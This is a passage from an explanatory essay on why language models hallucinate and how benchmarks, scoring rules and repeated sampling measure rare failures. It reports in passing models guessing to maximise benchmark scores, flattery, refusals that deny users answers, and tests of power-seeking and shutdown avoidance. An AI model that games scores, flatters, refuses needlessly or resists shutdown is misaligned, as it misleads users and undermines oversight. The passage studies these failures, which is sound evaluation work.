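where N is the number of training examples and |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, 364 for birthdays. With a billion examples and a perfectly calibrated model, the floor is 20 − 0.5 − 0.5, or about 19 per cent. With only a million examples, the allowance for sampling error takes up nearly 12 points and leaves a floor of about 8 per cent. "At least 20 per cent", the figure in the paper's own example, is therefore an approximation for very large training sets.

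Birthdays mentioned once in the training data matter to this result because they indicate how many people are missing from the data, not because models get those birthdays wrong. In the supplement to the paper, Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated learner that memorises every birthday in its training data, including those mentioned once, and picks dates at random for everyone else. All of its errors therefore concern people who are missing from the data. Its error rate is almost exactly 20 per cent, which shows that the floor can hardly be raised.

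Country capitals appear so often that their singleton rate is close to zero, and models rarely get them wrong. Kalai and colleagues also cite experiments by Miao and Kearns that largely support the predicted link between singletons and hallucination. But the theory does not explain every false answer. The titles of academic publications appear on web pages, in CVs and in other academics' bibliographies, so few should be singletons, yet chatbots are notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues attribute these errors to the model, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

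Poor models have a minimum error rate that developers can remove by building better ones. In the 1980s, typical language models chose each word from the two before it. Such a model cannot use earlier words to choose between "her mind" and "his mind" after "completely out of", so if the two are equally common it will be wrong at least half the time. More recently, the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 was asked in ten separate trials how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. It answered 2 or 3, probably in part because it receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and found the single D. Such redesigns will not supply facts missing from the training data, such as a person's birthday.

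### Why the floor applies only before further training

A model could avoid these errors by replying "I don't know", which is a valid reply in this theory but not in the diagonal argument. Calibration prevents a pretrained model from doing so consistently. Suppose that when an obscure person's birthday comes up in the training text, a date follows nine times in ten and an admission of ignorance the tenth time. A model that imitates the text will also give a date nine times in ten, whether or not it has any information about the correct one. Removing the errors from the training text and adding admissions of ignorance would therefore not solve the problem.

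If the model always declined instead, it would put all its probability on a reply that makes up only a tenth of the text. δ would then be 0.9, and the bound would fall below zero, so it would no longer rule anything out. The theorem has to assume calibration because it would be false without it.

The premise is reasonable for pretraining. If a model put too much total probability on the statements above the threshold, scaling them all down slightly would reduce the penalty that pretraining minimises, so an algorithm that settled on such a model would have missed an easy improvement. Evidence from GPT-4 also supports the premise. On multiple-choice questions, the model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy after pretraining, but less closely after reinforcement learning. OpenAI's preprint applies the premise only to base models because later training has goals other than imitation.

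Kalai and colleagues use "calibrated" in an unusual sense when they write that a well-behaved assistant should be poorly calibrated. They mean that its replies should not occur in the same proportions as in the training text. The assistant's confidence should still match its accuracy, which is the usual meaning of calibration.

This argument supports the intrinsic view better than the proofs about all computable models do, because it gives an error rate and concerns ordinary facts. It also traces the errors to fitting a model to text. According to the preprint, the analysis does not depend on transformers or on predicting one word at a time, so the change of architecture that Ackermann and Emanuilov's diagnosis would suggest is not enough to remove the minimum error rate. But the analysis applies to an unfinished model, and what happens to the errors afterwards depends on what developers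 reward.

### Why a guess beats a blank

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. If a model has no information about someone's birthday, guessing "10 September" gives it a 1 in 365 chance of a point, while answering "I don't know" gives it none. Whatever probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers, some guess has a higher expected score than abstaining. If two models have the same information, the one that guesses when uncertain will therefore score higher on average than the one that abstains.

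To see how common such scoring is, Kalai and colleagues examined ten tests featured on four influential leaderboards. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". These included multiple-choice exams such as MMLU-Pro and GPQA, the programming test SWE-bench, which scores an admission of uncertainty the same as a faulty repair, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions. The exception was WildBench, in which another language model grades replies to real users' requests from 1 to 10. Even there, the instructions suggest a 3 or 4 for a reply that does not help the user and a 5 or 6 for a fair reply that contains hallucinations. Ten tests are a small sample, but they were the ones developers were advertising. HELM, the collection behind one of the leaderboards, also has tests on which "I don't know" is sometimes the right answer, but they are not on its main list.

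Human raters also encourage guessing. Mohsin and colleagues point out that people often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, so a reward model trained on their ratings will score a plausible made-up answer higher than an admission of ignorance. Rewriting the scoring rules of public benchmarks would not change this.

OpenAI's figures for SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions, show how much the scoring rule matters. The older model, o4-mini, got 24 per cent right and 75 per cent wrong, and declined to answer 1 per cent. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22 per cent right and 26 per cent wrong, and declined 52 per cent. o4-mini scores higher if only accuracy counts. The table shows both models' scores with a deduction for each wrong answer.

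| Points deducted per wrong answer | o4-mini, score per 100 questions | GPT-5-thinking-mini, score per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 22 |
| 0.5 | −13.5 | 9 |
| 1 | −51 | −4 |
| 3 | −201 | −56 |

Deducting more than about 0.04 points for each wrong answer reverses the ranking of the two models. If each wrong answer loses a full point, a program that declined every question would score zero and beat both models. GPT-5-thinking-mini was right on only 46 per cent of the questions it answered, so it still guessed too often to score above zero under that rule.

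The argument is weaker on how scoring rules affect what developers do. OpenAI itself says that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues plausibly reason that scores guide the choice of data, algorithms and finished models, but they do not document a case in which a developer rejected a more truthful model for its lower accuracy. In their own example, OpenAI released the more cautious model although it scored two points lower, which shows that a company can resist the pressure to guess.

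### Stating the penalty in the question

Examiners have penalised wrong answers for decades, for instance in India's entrance exams for engineering and medicine and in earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues add that the model should be given the scoring rule, in what they call an open rubric. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses L points. If a model is right with probability c, its expected score from answering is c − (1 − c)L. This is positive exactly when c is greater than L/(1 + L), so a test-setter who wants answers only above a confidence threshold t should set L = t/(1 − t).

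For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. If a model is 60 per cent confident, its expected score from answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should decline. At 80 per cent, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so it should answer. The preprint mistakenly gives the penalty as 2, which the Nature version corrects. The error changes the best choice for a model that is 70 per cent confident, which would gain an average of 0.1 points by answering under a penalty of 2 but lose 0.2 under a penalty of 3.

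Test-setters can get the same effect by giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0.75 for an abstention and nothing for an error. The model with 60 per cent confidence then has an expected score of 0.6 if it answers and 0.75 if it abstains, so it again abstains.

No model can be best for everyone without a stated scoring rule, because the right amount of guessing depends on how much harm an error would do. Expanding an acronym wrongly is a nuisance, but giving the wrong capacity for a lift might kill someone. If each question states its scoring rule, the same model can guess freely in one case and hold back in the other. Kalai and colleagues propose adding such rules to the tests that developers already compete on.

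They tried this on the two small OpenAI models. In their own run of SimpleQA with no stated scoring rule, GPT-5-mini answered 16.0 per cent of the questions correctly and 20.8 per cent incorrectly, and declined the other 63.2 per cent, while o4-mini answered 20.6 per cent correctly. They then told both models that abstaining scored no points. GPT-5-mini almost entirely stopped declining, and its accuracy rose to 21.8 per cent, compared with 20.2 per cent for o4-mini.

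Under the ordinary instructions, GPT-5-mini was right on 43 per cent of the questions it attempted. When it had to attempt nearly all the rest, fewer than one in ten of the extra answers were right, so it had mostly been declining questions it would have got wrong. This is fairly direct evidence that one model had a useful, though imperfect, internal basis for saying "I don't know" at the right moment, which Ackermann and Emanuilov doubt that models have.

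### An experiment with four leading models

In their main experiment, Kalai and colleagues tested which kind of scoring would persuade a developer to adopt a technique that reduces hallucination. In February 2026, they ran SimpleQA on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The technique was a consistency check in which the model answered each question twice, independently, and then judged whether the answers agreed. If they did, it submitted the first. Otherwise, it declined to answer.

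Each cell of the table shows the result without the check before the arrow and the result with it after. The share of wrong answers is the published score without a one-point penalty minus the published score with it.

| Model | Right answers, no rule stated | Wrong answers, no rule stated | Average score, one-point penalty stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.46 → 0.55 |
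| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check removed between a third and two thirds of the wrong answers but lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer looking only at accuracy would have rejected it. Under the open rubric, it improved every score, whether the penalty was 1, 3 or 9 points.

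However, even a hidden penalty was enough to favour the check. When the researchers deducted a point per error without telling the models, the check still raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 0.43 to 0.52, and the other three models' scores rose too. Stating the penalty gave the models a chance to adjust, and this alone raised Grok 4's score without the check from 0.02 to 0.22.

Kalai and colleagues also report that the technique helped when errors carried no penalty, raising Gemini 3 Pro's score from 0.71 to 0.73. But in that condition they told the model never to abstain and had it choose the better of its two answers, which is a different technique. The experiment shows that a known remedy would score well under open rubrics. It involved no training, so it does not show that training a model on open rubrics would make it hallucinate less.

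*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in which a model earns an adjustable reward for saying "I don't know". Moderate rewards cut wrong answers significantly without badly hurting performance, especially in larger models. The past year offers some evidence on whether public scoreboards supply a similar incentive.

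### What happened to hallucination rates in 2026

In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced a test that follows much of this advice. They work for Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The test had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its main score adds a point for each right answer, deducts one for each wrong answer and gives zero for abstentions, on a scale from −100 to 100.

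Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate". *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 version with the easiest questions removed, defines it as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not fully correct, including partial answers and abstentions. A rate of 50 per cent means that the model gave a wrong answer to half of the questions it did not get fully right, not to half of all questions.

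On this measure, Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate in autumn 2026, at 4 per cent, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11 per cent. The company's October announcement, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 50 per cent, and its November announcement, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 59 per cent. At that rate, GPT-6.2 Astra would give about 24 wrong answers per 100 questions if it got 60 right, and about 18 if it got 70 right.

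The published scores make it possible to work out roughly how four other results divide up.

| Model | Right, share of all questions | Wrong, share of all questions | Hallucination rate | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | about 17% | 50% | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 22% | about 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | below 50% | below 5% | 4% | 46 or less |

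The most accurate model in the table has the highest hallucination rate, and the model with the lowest rate gets fewer than half the questions right. Which model is best depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalised. Claude Opus 5.5 scores higher than Gemini 4 Carbon if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about half the credit for a right one, and lower if the penalty is larger. All four models were pretrained on text, so the spread in hallucination rates from 4 to 69 per cent is strong evidence that a finished model's rate depends heavily on developers' later choices and is not fixed by the statistical floor.

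Hallucination rates have also fallen between successive models from the same company. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro led the new test in November 2025 with 53 per cent accuracy and a hallucination rate of 88 per cent. Only four of 40 models scored above zero. A month later the same model led a set of factuality tests from Google DeepMind (2025), whose results the company reports as accuracy. A model could therefore top a factuality ranking while giving false answers to most of the questions it could not answer correctly, which is what Kalai and colleagues complain about. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that the next release had a hallucination rate 38 percentage points lower.

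OpenAI made a similar improvement. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate fell from 92 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by four points. A company can therefore reduce guessing without giving up accuracy if the model also improves in other ways. The rate was later 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra, but the questions had changed by then, so the increase does not necessarily mean that OpenAI's models got worse.

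These falls came after a prominent test began to penalise guessing, which fits the benchmark view but does not prove that the test caused them. Developers were already working on hallucination before then, and they have not said how much this score influenced them. Companies also improved by different amounts under the same test.

### How far the scoreboards have changed

Artificial Analysis (2025) gave the same reason for its test as Kalai and colleagues had given for theirs: scoring without a penalty for wrong answers encourages models, and the laboratories that train them, to attempt every question. In January 2026 the company added the test to its Intelligence Index, a widely quoted overall ranking, and dropped three others, including MMLU-Pro, one of the ten tests in the survey (The Decoder, *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked*).

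The current index gives a weight of 10 per cent to accuracy on the test and 5 per cent to avoiding hallucination, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Even with that small weight, cutting a model's hallucination rate from 50 to 10 per cent adds two points to its total. When Gemini 4 Carbon took the lead, two points separated first and third place in the scores reported by Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026).

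The combination of weights also discourages guessing on that test more than the one-point penalty does. For a model with Claude Opus 5.5's results, turning an abstention into a wrong answer lowers the score about five times as much as turning it into a right answer raises it, so guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than roughly 80 per cent confident. This is partly because each right answer shrinks the group of questions over which the company calculates the hallucination rate, so the remaining errors make up a larger share of it.

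Most of the index still uses scoring that rewards guessing. A refined version of Humanity's Last Exam counts for 10 per cent and gives no credit for abstaining, and two tests of work at a computer terminal, worth 25 per cent together, are pass or fail. A legal test outside the index goes further than Kalai and colleagues ask, giving zero to any work with a material hallucination, however good the rest is. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises a record score on it. Companies will evidently compete on a test that penalises hallucinations when customers such as law firms care about them. The objection that leaderboards will never change was too pessimistic, but a developer who wants a high overall ranking still gains from guessing on many tests.

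### What abstaining costs

A low hallucination rate can be worthless, because a model can achieve one by refusing to answer. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, at 1 per cent. Each unnecessary refusal denies users an answer the model could have given, and a test with only unanswerable questions cannot detect this.

*Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) reports a small test of a system that includes an instruction to abstain when evidence is lacking. The test used three OpenAI models and 50 questions, some answerable and some not. Hallucination fell to between 0 and 4 per cent, and the system responded appropriately in 96 to 98 per cent of cases. But with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, it also declined 10 per cent of the questions it could have answered. Users might accept that trade-off for legal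 citations but resent it for low-stakes questions such as crossword clues.

Some guesses are useful even when they are probably wrong. Artificial Analysis makes an exception for programming, where a user can run code and discard it if it fails. The penalty for a wrong answer should depend on how much harm it would do and how easily someone can catch it. Kalai and colleagues concede that users seldom state any of this in a prompt, and that tests without a stated scoring rule are more realistic in this respect. A model that behaves well under open rubrics may therefore still have to infer the stakes in ordinary use.

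### Confidence that is itself wrong

A penalty helps only if the model can tell, to some degree, when it is likely to be wrong. Under the stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four leading models scored below zero without the consistency check. They would have scored higher by declining every question, so they were answering far too often given the penalties. Telling a model to answer only if it knows does not always prevent guessing either. The preprint describes asking DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday with that instruction. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

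Asking twice catches invented dates, because random dates rarely agree, but it misses any mistake the model repeats. In the four-model experiment, between 9 and 20 per cent of all questions still ended in a wrong answer after the check, and a model that had learned a common misconception would presumably pass the check every time. Search tools supply missing facts, but according to the preprint, right-or-wrong scoring still rewards a guess whenever the search finds nothing conclusive.

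Abstention is still useful despite both problems. If a model is overconfident but still more confident in its right answers than its wrong ones, a developer can compensate by raising the confidence required to answer. No finite penalty will prevent errors the model makes with complete confidence; only more knowledge or an outside check can.

### Failures that an error penalty does not reach

The remedy suits questions with one right answer that someone can look up. Kalai and colleagues sort replies into right, wrong and abstaining, and they acknowledge that these categories leave out a great deal. A biography may contain forty correct statements and one false one, and a model that is unsure of a date may sensibly say "in the autumn". If somebody asks about phones and means landlines, an accurate answer about mobiles is no help, and neither the prompt nor the reply reveals the mistake.

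Other failures need different tests. The preprint contrasts hallucination with a model's habit of opening replies with "Certainly", which a developer can address with a single test because avoiding the word doesn't lower the model's score on any other benchmark. ChatGPT's goblins were a similar fault. Flattery is closer to hallucination, because the ratings that OpenAI was using as a reward encouraged it. But deducting points for false answers would not have stopped GPT-4o from praising a user's rash plan, because a user who describes a plan has not asked a factual question.

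## What a test can predict about rare and individual failures

Better scoring rules may lead developers to build models that fail less often, but someone still has to estimate a model's failure rate before its release. A few hundred tests will measure a common failure well enough, but a rare failure is much harder to measure because it may not appear in any of them.

### When every test comes back clean

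Suppose a model has a failure rate of p and a developer runs n independent tests. Each test passes with probability 1 − p, so all of them pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The developer can then work out how high p could be before a clean run became surprising. By convention, statisticians draw the line at 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. If n tests produce no failures, then, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons for any n above 30. A surgeon who has performed an operation 100 times without a disaster can rule out a disaster rate above 3 per cent,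 but not one of 2 per cent.

For a model that passes 10,000 tests, the bound is 3 failures in 10,000 uses. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. If each of them sent one prompt a week, a failure rate at the bound would mean 360,000 failures a week. The true number could be zero, but the tests cannot rule out 360,000. Lowering the bound to one failure a week would take 3.6 billion tests without a failure.

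The rule holds only if the tests are a random sample of real use. If the developer's staff write the prompts, the bound applies to the kind of prompts staff write, which may be quite different from those customers send. The tests must also be independent. Running 100 prompts 100 times each produces 10,000 replies but samples only 100 prompts, so up to 3 per cent of users' prompts could still fail every time.

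Test results also depend on how many failures the grader catches. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) compared an automatic grader's judgements of 200 replies with a person's. The grader caught 76 per cent of the failures the person found. At that detection rate, the upper limit on the failure rate after 10,000 tests with no detected failures rises from 3 to about 4 in 10,000.

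The rule of three uses only the test results. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* criticises this and recommends that statisticians start from what they already know about the risk, because a deliberately cautious upper bound can distort later decisions that rely on it. For an observer with no such knowledge, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculated in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that, after a time t₀ without failure, the probability of getting through a further time t without failure should be taken as t₀/(t₀ + t). Counting prompts instead of hours, a model that has handled 10,000 prompts without failure has an even chance of handling the next 10,000 without failure, and about a one in 120,000 chance of getting through a week of 1.2 billion prompts without failure.

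### Why engineers do not certify aircraft by testing alone

Engineers who put software into aircraft and nuclear plants faced this problem decades before chatbots. The usual requirement for a critical aircraft system is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, according to a calculation cited by Littlewood and Strigini, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure, and an aircraft has many critical systems.

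Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test a claim that a system very rarely fails. In their example, a system with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or 1.1 million years, before failing. If engineers ran 10,000 copies side by side, they would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure, and one failure is too few for a reliable estimate.

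The two NASA researchers then considered whether engineers could save time by fixing bugs as they appear and extrapolating the improvement. In one experiment, a program's failure rate fell from 98 per cent of inputs to less than 0.1 per cent as programmers removed a handful of bugs. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last of these would take about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so each later fault takes longer to find and fixing it reduces the failure rate by less. In their data from a command and control system, total running time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the average time between failures grew less than fourfold.

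Another proposed shortcut is to have three teams write the same program separately and let the three versions vote. If each version fails once in a million inputs and their failures are independent, two versions will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But engineers cannot assume independence. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 separately written versions of a program each processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than independent programs would have. Littlewood and Strigini point out that some inputs are harder than others, so different teams tend to get the same ones wrong. Engineers would therefore have to measure how often the versions fail together, which brings back the original testing problem.

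Since testing cannot establish such low rates, engineers rely on other kinds of evidence and on the design of the whole system. They keep critical software simple and change proven designs in small steps. They put safety functions, such as a reactor's emergency shutdown, into small, separate subsystems that analysts can examine more thoroughly. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that engineers should design systems from the start so that mathematical proof is practicable. Regulators can also limit how much reliability anyone may claim. British nuclear guidance in the early 1990s did not let designers assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, whatever their tests showed. By the rule of three, 30,000 demands without a failure would support a claim of one failure in 10,000.

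Official standards have handled the gap differently. Aviation guidelines asked for good development practice without requiring a measured failure rate for software. Littlewood and Strigini objected that this meant demanding extreme reliability but accepting evidence that could not establish it. IEC 61508, an international safety standard, recommends statistical testing, but *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard also recognises that extremely high reliability is difficult to demonstrate that way.

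In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini returned to their argument. Cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests possible, so the doubt was now whether the simulator and the program checking the results were correct. Littlewood and Strigini also rejected a common reading of their work, that no software can be shown to fail less often than some fixed rate, such as once in 10,000 demands. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence people can feasibly collect.

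These arguments weaken the strong benchmark view mainly where a single failure could be catastrophic. A firm that can tolerate one bad reply in 1,000 from its shopping assistant needs about 3,000 tests without a failure, drawn from real conversations, which is fairly easy to do. Developers of language models can also copy the separate safety systems and the modest claims. Simplicity is harder to copy, because nobody can examine billions of parameters the way an engineer examines a few pages of shutdown code.

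### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

A clean test contains more information than the word "pass" suggests. Two prompts may both produce harmless replies, although one would produce a harmful reply once in 100 attempts and the other once in a billion. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these differences to forecast failures that have not happened yet. Most of the team worked at Anthropic. Their method has five steps:

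1. Collect a sample of prompts, for example 1,000, from the same source as the prompts the model will receive after release.
2. For each prompt, estimate the probability p that the model's reply will show the unwanted behaviour. The tester can sample many replies and count, or can read off the probability that the model gives to one particular harmful sentence, which is much cheaper.
3. Convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
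4. Take the ten highest scores and plot each one against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. Fit a straight line through the ten points.
5. Extend the line to rarer prompts. For a release that will receive 100,000 prompts, read off the score that one prompt in 100,000 should reach, and convert it back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a sample follow one of three patterns. One of these, the Gumbel pattern, makes the plot in step 4 approximately straight at the top end.

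The table shows an invented example in which the tester has measured the first two rows and forecasts the others.

| Number of prompts | Failure probability of the riskiest prompt | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | measured |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 | forecast |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 | forecast |

The measured probabilities are 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, so the exponent moved a third of the way to zero when the number of prompts grew tenfold. On the line, each further tenfold increase moves it a third of the remaining way, to −2.67 and then −1.78. A developer who saw no failures in 1,000 prompts would thus learn that a release with 100,000 prompts will probably include one that fails about once in every 60 attempts.

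Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote up to 100,000 prompts for each substance, so the researchers could check their forecasts against the larger set. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86 per cent of the time. Across a wider range of sample sizes, the figure was 72 per cent. Their method, which fitted a line to the top ten scores, underestimated the risk in 34 per cent of cases. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, underestimated it in 72 per cent of cases.

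A factor of ten is a generous margin, and some forecasts missed by much more. The average error across settings was a factor of about 50. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one fixed sentence, although a model can convey the same information in many ways. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a key term. In three cases out of four, they correctly forecast whether any prompt would succeed more than half the time.

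They also tested for misaligned actions, such as seeking power or avoiding being switched off, by asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions under up to 100,000 different sets of standing instructions. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average. The average error was 14 points when no instructions in the small sample had pushed that probability above one half. Developers most need a forecast in those cases, because the small sample has not revealed the problem.

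The method fails when the prompts change, because it assumes that the test prompts and the later prompts come from the same source. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers adapt and that users find new uses for a model. The forecast also depends on only ten prompts, so an unlucky sample can skew the fitted line. Their largest forecasts extrapolated by a factor of about 1,000, while going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion real ones would require a factor of a million. They expect the line to hold that far but have not shown that it does. Finally, somebody has to name the behaviour before anyone can estimate its probability. OpenAI could have used the method to forecast how often ChatGPT would mention goblins, but only if somebody had already thought to check for them.

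Even so, the results suggest that failures are predictable in some ways. A developer can sometimes forecast roughly how bad the worst prompt will be without having seen a failure. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) trains AI agents so that a small set of new tasks gives a better forecast of their worst case in use. Predictability would then be partly a design goal, although an agent that fails predictably may still fail often.

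Other researchers estimate the probability of rare events directly. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests that its estimates for single prompts could make forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues more precise. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI's simulation of real use estimates how common a behaviour will be but loses precision as the behaviour becomes rarer. The paper's method searches for replies that consume extreme amounts of computing resources and estimates how likely they are. Its estimates for twelve models varied substantially with the model and the assumed mix of prompts. An estimate of how likely a rare failure is therefore means little unless the tester also states which prompts it covers.

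### Asking the same prompt thousands of times

Most benchmarks use one or a few replies to each question. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five fairly small models 313 harmful requests, with no tricks to get round the models' safety training. They first generated a single reply to each request by always choosing the most likely token, then sampled 10,000 replies per request at a temperature of 1. They used an automatic judge to decide which replies were harmful.

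| Model | Requests with a harmful reply, one attempt | Requests with at least one harmful reply, 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

On one attempt, Phi-4 looks almost as safe as Olmo-3-7B and about as safe as the larger Llama model. After 10,000 attempts, the Llama model has failed on nearly three times as many requests as Phi-4. A benchmark with one reply per request would not have shown that difference.

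Some of the failures in the second column may be false alarms, however. A request counts as a failure if even one of its 10,000 replies is judged harmful, so the judge's mistakes add up. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 on every request, it would mark about 63 per cent of requests as failures for a perfectly safe model. Olmo's much lower figure suggests that the judge's error rate was not that high on every request. The practical danger also depends on who is asking. Someone who asks once is very unlikely to meet a failure that occurs once in 10,000 replies, but an attacker can use a script to ask repeatedly.

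Sampling 10,000 replies to every prompt takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues also developed a method that needs fewer. They alter a copy of the model so that it produces harmful replies more often, sample from the copy, and correct for the alteration. If the copy produces a particular harmful reply once in ten attempts and the original produces it once in 10,000, each appearance counts as a thousandth of a failure. The method used 10 to 20 times fewer replies than brute-force sampling and gave similar estimates. With 500 replies, the researchers could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. They also used it to estimate rates of sycophancy and hallucination.

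They also found that harmless rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. A developer who knows the exact failure rate of one prompt therefore knows little about the rate for a close paraphrase. Testing needs many prompts and many replies to each, and the developer must decide how to divide the budget between more prompts and more replies.

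Broadwater and Broadwater's experiment shows what each kind of testing is good for. They gave two small models 5,694 prompts from a safety benchmark, repeating each prompt five times in one run and 150 times in a later, separate run.

| | Qwen 2.5 7B, 5 replies | Qwen 2.5 7B, 150 replies | Gemma 3n E4B, 5 replies | Gemma 3n E4B, 150 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all replies that were unsafe | 7.50% | 7.54% | 0.63% | 0.63% |
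| Prompts with at least one unsafe reply | 771 | 1,554 | 84 | 290 |

Raising the number of replies per prompt from five to 150 barely changed the overall failure rate, because five replies to each of 5,694 prompts already make a sample of more than 28,000. But the number of prompts known to cause failures doubled for Qwen and more than tripled for Gemma. A prompt that fails once in 50 attempts on average will pass five tests in a row 90 per cent of the time, but 150 in a row only about 5 per cent of the time. A developer can therefore estimate the overall rate on a fixed set of prompts from a few replies to each, but needs more replies to find and fix the failures on individual prompts.

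The researchers then tested whether a program could pick out the prompts worth sampling further. They trained it on the results of the first five replies and on features of the prompts' wording and meaning, then had it rank the prompts that had not yet failed. For Qwen, 41 per cent of the prompts in the top tenth of the ranking went on to fail in the longer run, compared with 16 per cent of all prompts that had passed the first five tests. Retesting only that top tenth would have found 25 per cent of the hidden failures in Qwen and 19 per cent in Gemma, compared with 10 per cent for a tenth chosen at random.

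A much simpler rule, which picked the prompts most similar in meaning to ones that had already failed, did nearly as well for Qwen. Hidden failures therefore tend to occur on prompts similar to those with known failures, so testers can look there. But three quarters of Qwen's hidden failures were outside the top-ranked tenth of prompts, so a targeted second round of testing after a clean first round still misses many.

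Lowering a model's temperature, which makes its replies less random, does not eliminate failures either. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, sampled replies to a fixed set of safety prompts 100 times at each of several temperatures. The failure rate was 7.6 per cent at a temperature of 1, 6.8 per cent at 0.7 and 5.5 per cent at zero.

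Repeated sampling costs money, but users do it anyway once a model is released. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* that behaviour so rare that developers never observe it is likely to become prominent once enough people use the model. A developer who samples many times before release finds some of those failures first.

### Predicting which tasks a model will get wrong

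The predictions so far have been about rates, or about which prompts to check again. But a user with one question wants to know whether the model will answer it correctly. With people, a question's difficulty helps predict whether they will get it right, since someone who can solve differential equations can almost certainly add two numbers.

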